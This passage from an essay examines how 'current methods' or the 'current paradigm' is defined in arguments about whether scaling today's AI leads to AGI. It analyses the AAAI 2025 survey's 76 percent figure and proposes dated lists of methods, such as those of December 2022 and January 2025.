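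The optimist counts each new axis as part of the "current paradigm" once it succeeds. The claim that this paradigm suffices for AGI can then never fail, because a disappointing year only means that the next component has not arrived. The pessimist counts each new axis as a departure from the paradigm, so the claim that the paradigm is insufficient can't fail either, because any system that succeeds will contain something that came later.

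Most published definitions allow both moves. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments, defines "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledges that this is imprecise. Many of the works it lists concern deep learning and reinforcement learning, both of which R1 uses. An AGI developed from R1 would therefore probably refute a sceptic who accepted that definition, but not one who had said only that scaling language models is not enough.

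Jensen and colleagues are more careful, requiring a paradigm to be bounded so that some research projects fall outside it. They describe the current one as deep neural networks and foundation models (large pretrained models that serve as a basis for many applications). They propose six possible successors: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centered and quantum AI. The list, which they don't claim is complete, does not include reinforcement learning or test-time compute. They also quote Sam Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to "train and run it", and treat it as a claim about scaling foundation models. This suggests they would put reasoning models inside the current paradigm.

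Jensen and colleagues' multi-agent category is harder to apply. They contrast teams of specialized agents with single, centralized language models, which they consider weak at multi-step reasoning. Within a year, Moonshot AI was selling a language model that could divide a task among up to 100 copies of itself. This could mean that one of the six successors has arrived, or that the existing paradigm has gained another feature. Because Jensen and colleagues allow their categories to overlap, we can't use their definition to tell which.

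### What the AAAI survey measured

The best-known evidence of expert opinion on this question has the same ambiguity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. About 67 percent were mainly affiliated with universities and 19 percent with corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", in the report's words, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

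The 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent those on embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered. AAAI cautions in its chapter on embodied AI that the respondents were self-selected. The same caution would apply here, since researchers with strong opinions about AGI may have been the most likely to answer.

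The date of the survey is also unclear, and the report's introduction does not give it. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research*, published on 7 March 2025, says that the panel behind the report had worked since summer 2024. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says that AAAI asked its members "earlier this year", meaning 2025. That would put the survey between January and early March, when o1 was on sale and R1 was either about to appear or in the news. But the phrase may refer to the report's publication date. A respondent in October 2024 could have used o1-preview and o1-mini, but not the full o1 or R1.

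So did "current approaches" include reasoning models? News reports gave conflicting impressions:

- Live Science restated the question as one about scaling up large language models, and later described reasoning models as a sign of progress.
- TechSpot restated it as adding computing power and data to current models, which sounds like pretraining.
- Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI.
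- Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, treated test-time compute as a cheaper alternative to scaling, and quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's opinion that it was "unlikely to be a silver bullet".

The AAAI panel knew about reasoning models. Its chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's report on R1 and mentions research on "large reasoning models" as one way to make pretrained models reason more reliably. According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems still have basic shortcomings despite recent advances in test-time methods. These include poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. But this doesn't show what the respondents had in mind when they answered.

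Comments by Stuart Russell, who helped organize the report, offer some support for both answers. He said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had levelled off, as Landymore reports, which leaves open whether another kind of scaling could still bring benefits. But he told Live Science that the basic problem with current approaches is that they "all involve training large feedforward circuits", networks in which information passes through the layers in one direction. He thinks such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. A reasoning model uses that kind of network to produce each token, but each token then becomes input for the next, so the whole system can repeat steps in a way that a single pass can't. Whether Russell's objection fully applies to reasoning models depends on how much this loop compensates for the limits of the network.

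Another result suggests that many respondents would have doubted reasoning models too. AAAI reports that 61.8 percent of those who answered the question thought symbolic techniques, such as formal logic, would have to make up at least half of a system capable of human-level reasoning. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought does not make a language model much more symbolic. But people who answered before R1 had seen little of what RLVR could do, and some might have changed their minds by the end of 2025.

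### Definitions with a date and a list

The remedy is to fix the meaning of "current" before the results come in. A definition could give a date and list the components in commercial use at that time:

- *The methods of December 2022*: a transformer pretrained to predict text, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and prompts that ask for a chain of thought.
- *The methods of January 2025*: the same components, plus RLVR, long chains of thought learned through it, and a vote or a verifier to choose among parallel attempts.

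Both the 2022 and the 2025 definitions would allow any amount of compute and data and any improvement in efficiency, but would count a new training objective or parameters that change during use as an addition. The reasoning models are a departure under the 2022 definition but not under the 2025 one. A scaled-up R1 could therefore refute a sceptic who uses the 2025 definition and says that the listed methods will never produce AGI.

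One problem with such definitions is that whether the reasoning models count as new depends on whether the definition lists "existing" or "commercial" methods. STaR had already trained a language model on its own correct reasoning in 2022, so a list of every method that existed in December 2022 would include something very close to RLVR, but a list of the methods companies were using would not.

A fixed list also goes out of date. By 2030 every leading model will probably contain something that no list from 2025 mentions, and no company will spend billions of dollars on a model restricted to old methods to settle the question. If any addition counts as a departure, the pessimist again wins automatically.

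To avoid that, the definition has to specify how large an addition must be to count, as srconstantin did by giving examples of major and minor advances. The transformer, which appeared later in 2017, is a network design, so it belongs with LSTMs and convolutional networks among the minor advances. Every leading language model depends on the transformer, so the essay's prediction that strong AI would need at least minor advances looks good so far. Its main prediction, that strong AI will take a conceptual breakthrough, remains open. RLVR is not a network design, so classifying it means judging whether it is closer in importance to an LSTM or to backpropagation. The examples make that judgment easier to debate, but people can still disagree.

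AAAI could have asked its members about the 2022 methods and the 2025 methods separately. Comparing the answers would have shown how much the reasoning models had changed expert opinion, which the 76 percent figure can't show. But the questions would have been long and technical, and fewer people might have answered them because the survey let respondents skip whole topics.
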